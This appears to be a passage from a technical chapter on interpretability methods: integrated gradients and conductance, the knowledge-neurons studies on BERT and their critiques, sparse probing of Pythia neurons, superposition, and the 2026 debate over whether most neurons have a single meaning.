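The plain gradient and gradient times activation both rely on the slope at a single point. They therefore give both neurons a score of 0 at a plural noun in the earlier two-neuron network, whose output is 4·min(1, h1 + h2), even though the output depends on the two neurons together.

Gradient times activation can also overestimate a neuron's effect. If the output is max(y − 1, 0) and neuron y has an activation of 1.1, the output is 0.1. The gradient is 1, so the neuron's score is 1.1, eleven times the output.

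Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to solve the first problem. The method starts from a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It then moves in a straight line to the real input x and adds up the slopes along the way. The score of input i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

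where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In practice, an average over 20 to 300 points on the line replaces the integral. The scores have a property called completeness, which means that they add up to the change in the output:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

If h1 and h2 rise together from 0 to 1 in the two-neuron network, both equal α and their sum is 2α. The slope for each neuron is 4 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so it averages 2. Each neuron therefore gets a score of 2, and the scores add up to 4, the full change in the output. If h1 rises from 0 to 1 while h2 stays at 1, the sum never falls below 1, so the slope is 0 throughout and h1 gets a score of 0.

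| How the neurons move from 0 to 1 | Score of h1 | Score of h2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both together | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| h1 first, then h2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Each alone, with the other fixed at 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows both satisfy completeness, so Sundararajan and colleagues use symmetry to choose between them. Among methods that follow a single path, only the straight-line method always gives the same score to two inputs that play the same role and have the same values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that such proofs cover only a class of methods chosen in advance. A method that averages over several paths can also be symmetric, and may give different scores. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while averaging over the two orders in which the inputs can be changed from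 the baseline gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective".

### Conductance

Integrated gradients was designed for inputs, which a researcher can move along a straight line. A hidden neuron's activation depends on the input and may follow a curved path as the input changes. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended the method to hidden neurons with a score called conductance. For a neuron y, it is

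Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

The first derivative is the neuron's effect on the output, and the second is the input's effect on the neuron. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) proved that this total equals integrated gradients along the neuron's own path. In the example, h1 and h2 each have a conductance of 2 if they rise at the same rate, but h1 has all 4 if it reaches 1 before h2 starts to rise. The conductances of all neurons in a layer add up to the change in the output.

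Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with simpler scores for the filters in an image classifier, and which score did best depended on the test. A filter is a group of neurons that apply the same weights at different positions in the image. Over 100 images, the correlation between a filter's score and the effect of ablating it was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for the activation alone. They argue that this test favours gradient times activation because ablating filters one at a time is so similar to taking a gradient. They also trained small classifiers on the five top-scoring filters, and accuracy was 69% with filters chosen by conductance and 57% with filters chosen by gradient times activation. With 20 filters, the gap narrowed to 88% against 84%.

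The choice of score can matter much more in language models. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports benchmark results for scoring attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks. On four subject-verb agreement tasks, the results for integrated gradients and for the product of gradient and activation differ by at most 0.04. On four arithmetic tasks, the product gets 0.14 every time, while integrated gradients gets between 0.91 and 1.20.

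### How Dai and colleagues searched for facts

Earlier work had suggested that feed-forward blocks act as memories. Each neuron in the hidden layer becomes active when the block's input matches the neuron's incoming weights, called its key. The neuron then adds its outgoing weights, called its value, to the block's output in proportion to its activation. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) hypothesised that some of these neurons express particular facts, and named them knowledge neurons.

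They represented each fact as a triple, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), and had BERT fill in the blank in "The capital of Ireland is __". A published dataset supplied 27,738 facts from 34 relations, with more than eight ways of wording each relation on average. For each fact, the search works as follows:

1. Write prompts that express the fact in different ways and leave the answer blank.
2. For each prompt, score every neuron in the hidden layers of the feed-forward blocks at the position of the blank.
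3. Keep the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score for that prompt.
4. Of these, keep the neurons that pass for more than 70% of the prompts.

The last step is meant to remove neurons that respond to the syntax or vocabulary of one prompt. For each relation, Dai and colleagues then adjusted the 70% threshold in steps of five percentage points until the relation's facts had an average of two to five neurons each.

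The score of a neuron w is

Attr(w) = w̄ · ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

where w̄ is the neuron's normal activation and P is the probability of the correct answer. Only the scored neuron moves in this formula, and the others in its layer keep their normal values. The integral of a slope is the total change, so the formula reduces to

Attr(w) = P(w̄) − P(0)

This is exactly the drop in BERT's probability when the neuron is set to zero. As published, the method is therefore equivalent to single-neuron ablation, and it also misses neurons that can replace each other. Two such neurons, like h1 and h2, both score 0.

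The program probably moved many neurons at once, perhaps a whole layer, rather than one at a time. Moving each of the 36,864 neurons separately through 20 steps, for nine prompts, would take about 6.6 million gradient calculations, far too many for the average of 13.3 seconds per fact that Dai and colleagues report. If so, neurons that back each other up would share the credit, as in the first row of the table above, and the scores would no longer equal the effects of ablation.

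### Four neurons per fact

The search found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers of BERT. Dai and colleagues adjusted the threshold until the number was between two and five, so the average is not evidence that a fact depends on about four neurons. An example in the code library *knowledge neurons*, which reimplements the search, uses thresholds of 0.3 and 50%.

The baseline used the same procedure but scored each neuron by its activation. It found 3.96 neurons per fact, but two facts with different relations shared 1.92 of them on average, compared with 0.09 for the gradient method. The gradient method is clearly more specific, but two facts with the same relation still shared 1.23 of its neurons on average. Some of these neurons may therefore respond to the relation or to the type of answer, such as a city, rather than to the fact.

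To test whether the neurons affect BERT's answers, Dai and colleagues set them to zero or doubled their activations.

| Change to the neurons | Gradient method | Activation baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | correct answer's probability falls by 29.03% | falls by 1.47% |
| Doubled | rises by 31.17% | falls by 1.27% |

These changes are relative, so a fall of 29% takes a probability of 0.60 to about 0.43, which may still be the highest of any word. The answer therefore depends on much more than these neurons. The comparison also favours the gradient method, because its published score is the effect of setting a neuron to zero. The method therefore selects neurons for the effect being tested, while the baseline does not. Doubling the activations is a more independent test, but a neuron with a large positive slope would pass it regardless of what it stores.

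In the online discussion *knowledge neurons in pretrained transformers*, a commenter on the first version of the paper made a similar point, writing that the attribution method may just be a slightly noisy way to search for neurons whose removal does damage. He also doubted that amplifying neurons would easily improve BERT's answers if they really retrieved a stored fact.

### Activations on new text

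The strongest evidence that the neurons are specific comes from text that wasn't used to find them. Dai and colleagues collected web passages for every fact. Some contained both the subject and the answer, while others contained the subject but not necessarily the answer. They masked the answer in the first kind and random words in the second. The fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485 in the first kind, 0.019 in the second and −0.018 in random passages. The baseline's neurons averaged 2.472, 2.312 and 2.244.

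The comparison shows that the neurons respond to more than the subject's name. But the two kinds of passage also differ in the hidden word, which was the fact's answer only in the first kind. A neuron that is active whenever BERT is about to predict "Dublin", for any reason, could produce the same result.

Individual examples partly answer this objection. The neurons for Ireland's capital were most active in passages that called Dublin the capital, and least active in passages that mentioned Dublin and Ireland without calling Dublin the capital. The commenter found this unsurprising, since Dai and colleagues had selected the neurons using prompts that contained the idea of a capital. The examples don't show whether the neurons are specific to this fact or respond to capitals in general.

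### Rewriting a fact

Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts in BERT. They subtracted the vector for the old answer from the outgoing weights of a fact's neurons and added eight times the vector for the new one. BERT's answer changed in 48.5% of cases and became the intended one in 34.4%. The same edit to random neurons changed the answer in 4.7% of cases and never produced the intended one.

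Random neurons are a weak baseline. A neuron adds its outgoing weights to the output in proportion to its activation, so editing a neuron that is barely active on the prompt does almost nothing. The commenter argued that editing any active neuron should have roughly the same effect as editing the ones the search found. Testing this claim would require editing active neurons that scored low in the search.

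In another experiment, Dai and colleagues erased whole relations by setting the outgoing weights of 20 neurons to zero. They measured perplexity, which is higher when the model gives lower probabilities to the correct words. For places of birth, perplexity rose by 106.6% on the erased relation and 1.1% on the others. For places of work, it rose by 141.2% and 10.1%. The erasure mainly affected the chosen relation, but this doesn't show that the neurons hold individual facts.

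### The same search finds grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the search to grammar. They used 1,000 sentences in which BERT had to choose "this" or "that" before a singular noun and "these" or "those" before a plural one. The search again found a few neurons, even though the correct choice is not a fact about the world.

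One neuron in the upper layers stood out for plural nouns and another for singular ones. The search picked the plural neuron for every combination of a noun with "these" or "those", and the singular neuron for 93% of combinations with "this" and 75% with "that". The grammatical neurons were in the same layers as the fact neurons, and the scores were similarly concentrated for grammar and facts.

Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as "two", "both" and "several" less likely, although the search for the neuron had not used them. This is good evidence that the neuron has a general role in grammatical number. But "scattered" also became less likely, and English grammar allows that word before a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together, not the grammatical rule.

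Niu and colleagues also counted how often suppressing the neurons changed BERT's preference from the right form to the wrong one. In the worst case, this happened in 5.2% of the sentences, lowering accuracy from 100% to 94.8%. Lakretz and colleagues caused far more errors by ablating a single LSTM unit, but only on sentences with a misleading noun before the verb. In Niu and colleagues' sentences, the noun was next to the blank, so BERT probably had many other cues. Harder sentences might have revealed a larger effect.

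For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation by other researchers in which editing knowledge neurons gave the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. They conclude that the neurons hold patterns of word use, not knowledge. The low success rates count against the idea that a few neurons hold an entire fact. The grammatical results are compatible with fact storage, since a network could keep both facts and grammar in its feed-forward blocks. But they also show that the search finds neurons that influence whatever word the researcher asks about, so finding neurons for a fact is not evidence of a special mechanism for facts.

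Niu and colleagues add a philosophical argument based on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a more powerful editing method that rewrites the weights of one feed-forward layer so that a given subject leads to a new answer. The edited models gave the new answer in over 96% of cases for GPT-2 XL and in all cases for Llama 2. But after an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After an edit that made the model name a lawyer as the person to see for a toothache, it still named a dentist for "tooth pain".

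They don't count something as knowledge unless it carries over to the reverse statement and to synonyms. This is a reasonable standard for an edit, but a failed edit is weak evidence about the original fact. The model may have learned "The capital of Canada is Ottawa" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" separately. If so, editing the first would leave the second unchanged.

### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

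*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a successful edit at the place a search has identified shows that the fact was there. It studied GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and located facts by causal tracing, which works on layers instead of neurons. Causal tracing first adds random noise to the subject's word vectors so that the model no longer gives the right answer. In one example, the noise lowered the probability the model assigned to "Seattle" as the location of the Space Needle from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then copies part of the undisturbed computation back in and measures how much of the probability returns.

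Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME to edit each one at several different layers. If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, an edit should work best at the layers with the strongest tracing effects. At layer 6, where researchers usually apply ROME to this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

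Part of the reason is that there was little variation to explain. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. But this further weakens the inference from editing to storage, because if an edit works at almost any layer, its success doesn't show where the fact was stored. Hase and colleagues name Dai and colleagues among the researchers who validated a location by changing it, and object that such tests don't show whether the same change would work elsewhere. Hase and colleagues did not test edits to knowledge neurons, which succeed far less often than ROME's and may depend more on location.

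### Scores that survive randomisation

A more basic check on an attribution score is whether it depends on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this check on saliency maps for image classifiers, which mark the pixels that supposedly matter most for a classification. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, working from the output back to the input, and computed the maps again.

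The maps based on plain gradients changed considerably, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same maps for a network with random weights as for a trained one. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, an image filter that involves no learning. A person could easily mistake such a map for an explanation, because one would expect a bird classifier to use the edges of the bird.

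Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of the bird after much of the network had been randomized. The ranking of pixels by absolute score also stayed similar, but the correlation fell to about zero when the scores kept their signs. Both methods multiply by the input, so a pixel with a large value tends to get a large positive or negative score regardless of what the network has learned.

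In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. The plain gradient maps again changed substantially, while the integrated gradients maps still showed the shape of the input and differed mainly in their signs.

These tests and Hewitt and Liang's control tasks share the idea that a result is not evidence of something if it hardly changes when that thing is removed. A control task keeps the network and changes the probe's labels, while randomising the weights changes the network, as in Zhang and Bowman's comparison with untrained networks. Shuffling the network's training labels looks more like a control task, except that the network, rather than the probe, memorises the labels.

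A control task also measures a probe's selectivity, while the randomisation tests can only rule methods out. A method that produced random scores would pass easily because its map would differ for every network. Whether a method passes can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that don't modify the gradients during backpropagation do produce different maps when the weights are randomised.

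For neurons, the activation takes the place of the pixel value. A very active neuron could get a high score in any network because the formula multiplies by its activation. Dai and colleagues' baseline is a partial check on this, since it ranks neurons by activation alone and found neurons with very different effects. They did not repeat the search in a BERT with random weights. Another useful control would be to search for neurons that support a false answer, such as Paris as the capital of Ireland, and see whether the scores and the number of neurons are similar to those for the true answer.

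### Fact neurons in recent work

Recent work supports the claim that some neurons strongly influence which facts a model recalls, but gives much less support to the claim that each fact has its own few neurons. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) still cites Dai and colleagues as part of the strong evidence that feed-forward blocks store facts, but a block could store facts even if each one were spread over hundreds of neurons. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) uses gradient attribution for a different purpose, to select neurons related to social bias.

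*Darkness Visible* (2026) presents the most direct challenge by repeating the attribution method on 20 factual prompts in one layer of a language model. On average, 7.3 of the 20 top-scoring neurons for a prompt belonged to a fixed group of 27, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance. Eight of them appeared in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, even though the answers were as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter". Setting the top 20 to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points. The paper concludes that these neurons direct the model towards common function words and do not store facts.

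This is a serious problem for the method, but 20 prompts and one layer are a small sample. Dai and colleagues found almost no shared neurons between facts with different relations, so the result may not hold for BERT. It is also odd that removing high-scoring neurons helped, because the published formula implies that removing a neuron with a positive score lowers the probability of the answer. Either removing neurons together has a different effect from removing them one at a time, or the replication computed the scores differently.

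The amount of computation required is another obstacle in large models. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* notes that existing attribution methods are hard to apply to individual neurons at this scale. It proposes a score that doesn't need repeated gradient calculations, and separates "value neurons", which contribute directly to the answer, from "query neurons", which activate the value neurons. A search that measures only direct contributions would miss the query neurons.

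High importance scores can also be a poor guide to which neurons matter. *ACE* (2025) tested the open model Qwen3-8B on questions that require several steps of reasoning. Removing 27 neurons that had high scores but no interpretable link to the correct answer left the model with 59.4% accuracy. Removing 27 neurons associated with the word for the answer lowered accuracy far more. However, the model may need those neurons to say the word rather than to remember the fact.

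Other findings suggest that facts are spread across many neurons. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for neurons that respond to a relation, such as that between a company and its chief executive, in two sizes of Llama 2. Switching off more of these neurons damaged more facts, and the effect varied widely from fact to fact. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025) cites evidence that different sets of neurons can encode the same fact. If so, such a fact has no single set of neurons to find, and ablating one set may leave it intact.

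The best recent evidence for single-neuron selectivity is for people and things rather than individual facts. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looked for "entity cells", neurons that respond reliably to one entity's name across many prompts. Suppressing such a neuron made the model lose access to facts about that entity. Activating it at a placeholder word often restored access. The experiment compared this with activating other entities' neurons, which is a stricter control than activating random neurons because other entities' neurons can also influence factual answers. The effects were common but not universal, and were clearest for popular entities. Such a neuron may give access to many facts about an entity while those facts are stored elsewhere.

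## Sparse probing and neurons with several meanings

A neuron that reliably responds to one person's name may also respond to many unrelated things. A researcher who starts from the name will probably miss these other responses, because they look mainly at text about that person. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) therefore used probes to find neurons for more than 100 concepts, then checked some of these neurons on much larger amounts of ordinary text. Some turned out to be polysemantic, while others seemed to respond to a single concept. In October 2026, researchers began to argue publicly about which kind is more common.

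### Probes with a fixed number of neurons

A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier with nonzero weights on at most k neurons. An L1 penalty also removes neurons, but controls their number only indirectly. Gurnee and colleagues trained k-sparse probes on the hidden layers of the feed-forward blocks in seven open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, from the Pythia family. The concepts came from ten collections, including human languages, programming languages, parts of speech, two-word phrases and facts about people, such as their occupation.

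Trying every group of k neurons is impractical, since a layer of 2,000 neurons has about 1.3 billion groups of three. Gurnee and colleagues chose the neurons as follows:

1. Compare each neuron's average activation with and without the concept, and keep the neurons with the largest differences.
2. Train a probe on these neurons, keep the ones with the largest absolute weights and train a new probe on those. Repeat with fewer neurons each time, from 256 down to 1.
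3. For small k, replace step 2 with an optimisation algorithm that finds the best group of k neurons and proves that no other group is better.

The algorithm in step 3 addresses an objection by Antverg and Belinkov, who showed that a probe's score depends on both the ranking and the probe. If a group of neurons is provably the best for a linear probe, a bad ranking can't be the reason for a low score. But the group is provably the best only among neurons that passed step 1, which tests each neuron separately. In an earlier example, subtracting neuron B, which carried only background activity, from neuron A gave a perfect probe for plural number. Step 1 would discard B because its average is the same on singular and plural words.

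A probe on one neuron is only a threshold on its activation, so it can't memorise separate labels for thousands of words the way Hewitt and Liang's larger probes did. But it can still pick out a neuron for the wrong concept. Suppose a researcher is looking for a neuron for politicians and contrasts their names with random words. A neuron for people in general will score well, because few random words refer to people. If the researcher contrasts politicians' names with other people's names, a neuron for anything political will score well instead.

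### Reading the effect of k

Gurnee and colleagues scored each probe by its F1 on new text. F1 combines precision, the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct, with recall, the share of positive examples that the probe finds:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A precision of 0.4 and a recall of 1 give an F1 of 0.57, whereas their ordinary average is 0.7.

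If a probe on one neuron has an F1 of 0.95 and a probe on 256 neurons has 0.96, the single neuron is nearly sufficient for the classification. If the F1 is 0.4 with one neuron and 0.95 with ten, the classification needs several neurons. Superposition would produce the second pattern, but other causes could too. Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for athletes in different sports, so a probe for "athlete" needs several neurons even if each has a clear meaning. A researcher can rule out superposition here by checking which neurons are active together, since each athlete activates only one.

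That check fails when a concept is a combination of simpler ones. A model might represent a living female footballer with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football. A probe would need all three neurons, and they would be active together, as they would be in superposition.

A probe that uses one neuron can also score highly when other neurons carry the same information, because adding them would give the probe nothing new. Gurnee and colleagues recommend removing the selected neurons and repeating the search to find the others.

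### The French neuron

Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that track the kind of text in the input. They averaged each neuron's activation over a passage and trained probes to predict the passage's language or source. They found neurons that were active almost only in French, in the programming language Go or in documents from the US patent office. An average over a passage can't distinguish a neuron for French from one for French nouns, so they also recorded the activations on every token. The Go neuron was active on the word "return" in Go code but not on the same word in other programming languages.

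They then fixed single neurons at zero and measured the model's loss at predicting the next token. In the smallest Pythia model, ablating one neuron raised the loss on French passages by an average of 8% and hardly changed it on other text. In the largest, ablating one neuron raised the loss on French by only 0.2%. The small model has about 12,000 feed-forward neurons and the large one about 524,000, so the large model may well have other neurons that carry the same information. Later layers may also compensate for the ablated neuron. These results suggest that a neuron's importance can't be reliably inferred from how well it identifies a language.

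Gurnee and colleagues believe these neurons are monosemantic, meaning each responds to one concept, but they stress that this is hard to prove. The French neuron is also active on French names in English text, and many programming-language neurons are inactive on code comments. To prove it for the French neuron, someone would have to decide what counts as French and then search billions of tokens for exceptions, because a sufficiently rare second meaning would not show up in a random sample.

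### Why a high score can hide other meanings

One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but paper titles made up less than half of the text that activated it. Gurnee and colleagues found that the other activations came from section titles. The test had missed these activations because section titles are rare in a random sample of other text.

Suppose a text has one million words, of which 1,000 are in paper titles and 1,500 in section titles. A neuron is active on exactly these 2,500 words. A researcher tests it on the 1,000 words from paper titles and 1,000 words drawn at random from the rest of the text. Only one or two of the random words are likely to come from section titles.

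| | Test set | Whole text |
|---|---|---|
| Words from paper titles that activate the neuron | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Other words that activate it | about 2 | 1,500 |
| Precision | 99.8% | 40% |
| Recall | 100% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.999 | 0.57 |

The neuron behaves the same way in both columns. A larger random sample with the same balance of positive and negative examples would not help, because section titles would be just as rare in it. The researcher needs either a sample with the natural proportions of positive and negative examples, or negative examples chosen to resemble paper titles.

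In this example the neuron represents titles in general, a broader but coherent concept. Low precision with high recall can also mean that a neuron is polysemantic, while high precision with low recall suggests that its concept is narrower than the label. In the largest Pythia model, one neuron was active on every passive verb but also on neighbouring prepositions and some other participles. Another was active on most verbs but not on passive ones. Neither neuron matches a standard grammatical category, and there is no particular reason to expect the model to use those categories.

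Looking at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, as Na and colleagues did, can be just as misleading. One neuron in the smallest Pythia model responds to many unrelated phrases. When Gurnee and colleagues looked up its 20 strongest activations in 10 billion tokens of text, 16 were on the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". Someone who saw only those examples would probably have called it a neuron for a German word.

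### Superposition in the early layers

Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition in how models represent two-word phrases such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. A model receives the words as separate tokens, so it has to recognise the phrase at some point, and common phrases far outnumber the neurons in a layer. The researchers trained probes for 21 phrases, using negative examples that contained only one of the two words, such as "social media" and "national security".

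Many single neurons separated the phrase from these examples almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many different phrases. One neuron that was active on "prime factors" was also active on a phrase beginning "International Coven". No single neuron therefore gave later layers enough information to distinguish text about prime factors from other text.

Several such neurons can identify a phrase together if their other meanings don't overlap. The table gives invented activations for three neurons.

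| Phrase | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| prime factors | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| magnetic field | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| human resources | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each neuron is more active on another phrase than on "social security", so a threshold on one neuron can't isolate that phrase. A threshold of 7 on the sum of their activations can, partly because only one two-word phrase can end at a given word, so the activations for "prime factors" and "magnetic field" are never added together. Gurnee and colleagues found three real neurons in one layer whose summed activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in their data.

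The result shows that the information can be recovered from the sum, but we can't tell from the activations alone whether later layers use the sum.

The weights provide further, indirect evidence of superposition. In simplified theoretical models of superposition, neurons have large incoming weights and a strongly negative bias, a constant added before the neuron's non-linear function. The bias keeps the neuron inactive unless the input closely matches its weights, which reduces interference between concepts. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the size of each neuron's incoming weights by its bias and found that the first quarter of the layers stood out in every model they tested. They conclude that these layers use much more superposition than the rest. This inference depends on how well the simplified models describe real ones, since neurons could have such weights for other reasons.

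### Larger models

On average, larger Pythia models needed fewer neurons to represent a concept, but the trend varied between collections. Representations of programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated as models grew, while those of parts of speech and two-word phrases hardly changed. For some of the simplest properties of text, the smallest models had the most concentrated representations.

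Gurnee and colleagues suggest that increasing a model's size has two opposing effects on how concentrated concepts appear. Larger models can learn rarer concepts, and so acquire neurons for facts that small models don't represent. They can also replace one general neuron with several specific ones. A small model may have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A probe for "capital letters" then needs more neurons, so the concept looks less concentrated even though each neuron is more specific.

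These explanations are plausible but largely untested. The comparison also uses each model's best test score across its layers, which slightly favors larger models because they have more layers.

### Replacing neurons with learned features

Many researchers responded to polysemantic neurons by looking for a better unit of analysis. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, citing a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The main alternative is the feature learned by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a model's activations. The autoencoder converts the activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, called features, only a few of which may be active at once. It then rebuilds the vector by adding up one fixed direction for each active feature. Researchers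 hope that each feature represents one concept.

Researchers can train k-sparse probes on these features as well as on neurons. In the invented example with three phrase neurons, a good autoencoder would have a single feature for "social security", and a probe with k = 1 could use it. But a sparse autoencoder computes its features from the activations, so by the data-processing inequality the features can't add any information about the concept. A probe on the features could do better than one on the activations only if the features make that information easier to extract, for instance when there are few labelled examples.

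This advantage seems to have been hard to obtain in practice. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blogger's overview of the field, reports that learned features generally did no better than simpler methods on practical tasks such as lie detection. It also reports that different teams got different features from the same model, and that a feature that seemed to mean "God" could be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. This is an outsider's summary and gives no figures, so it is limited evidence.

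In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used gradient attribution to trace which neurons contribute to an output, and found that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders. This further weakened the case for replacing neurons. However, sparsity concerns how many units a computation needs, and a neuron can be one of those few and still have several meanings.

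### The cat-and-car neuron reconsidered

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI start-up Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that rejects much of the evidence for polysemantic neurons. He had helped produce some of that evidence as a co-author of the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. He now argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers mistook ordinary generalisation for a network packing unrelated concepts into the same neuron.

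In his new account, the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape, like the pointed face of a cat or the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

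This is a better explanation than "cats and cars" because it also covers objects that nobody had in mind when they first described the neuron. It resembles Mu and Andreas's finding that a unit labelled "bullring" responds to sports fields in general. But it may not be complete. Head Topics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. Edited images could show whether a cat's face activates the neuron much more than an equally sharp V on a blank background. If it does, the shape alone does not explain the neuron's behaviour.

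Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but he says 99–100% are in the new one. He trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, and neurons in the smaller ones had broader meanings, such as many kinds of car, rather than several unrelated meanings. If networks use superposition when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should have shown it most clearly. This may be his most interesting evidence, though it depends on his own judgement of which neurons are interpretable.

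General neurons split into more specific ones in larger networks, which fits what Gurnee and colleagues saw in Pythia. The phrase neurons they found fit this account less easily, because "prime factors" and "International Coven" have no obvious common meaning.

Cammarata would probably look for the common meaning in how a neuron with several meanings developed. He describes "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another neuron, described in a passage that thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*, responded to "pr", to strings of apparently random characters in web addresses and to some Bengali words. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found that they were also "pr" words.

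### How many neurons have one main meaning?

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion weights, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Each neuron in this kind of model computes two weighted sums, passes one through a non-linear function and multiplies the result by the other. Since the other sum can be negative, the neuron can activate strongly in either direction.

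Counting poles is more lenient than counting neurons. A neuron that is strongly positive for one concept and strongly negative for an unrelated one counts as two poles with one meaning each. If 90% of poles had one main meaning and the two poles of a neuron were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main meaning on each side, and for many of them the two meanings would differ.

The older model GPT-2 XL allows a more direct comparison with earlier work. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, randomly sampled 500 of its neurons and judged about 70% to have one main meaning. The 2023 study that he began at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of the model's neurons interpretable. The margin of error on the 70% figure is about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference.

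The two figures measure different things, however. The 2023 scores reflected how well GPT-4 could predict a neuron's activations from its own description of the neuron. A neuron with one clear meaning could score badly if GPT-4 described it poorly, or if its weaker activations were hard to predict. Cammarata counts neurons with one main function, which requires judging whether each neuron's activations belong together. The 2023 figure also depends heavily on the threshold. Only about 0.3% of the neurons scored 0.8 or more, while what Cammarata calls the study's most generous measure gives 1.7%.

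The jump from 1.7% to 90% is even harder to interpret, because the model also changed and the 90% counts poles instead of neurons. Thezvi, who is broadly positive about the essay, makes the same point, saying the essay did not establish a like-for-like improvement. The 70% figure is for GPT-2 XL, the same model as the 1.7% figure, so better tools and a different criterion probably account for much of the jump, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

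Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump is weakly active on MAGA hats and people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic is weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. Considering only strong activations, he estimates from small samples that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, but he attaches little importance to the exact figure.

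### Nanda's objection

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, thinks the criterion for a single meaning is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him, and that he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

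The "do it yourself" neuron shows why the criterion matters. Each new meaning is related to the previous one, but no one could predict "do it yourself" from "iy". If any chain of related meanings counts as one job, a neuron can have a long list of meanings and still pass. Its history may explain why the meanings share a neuron, but predicting its activations still requires the list. But a criterion that allows no variation would fail the French neuron for responding to French names.

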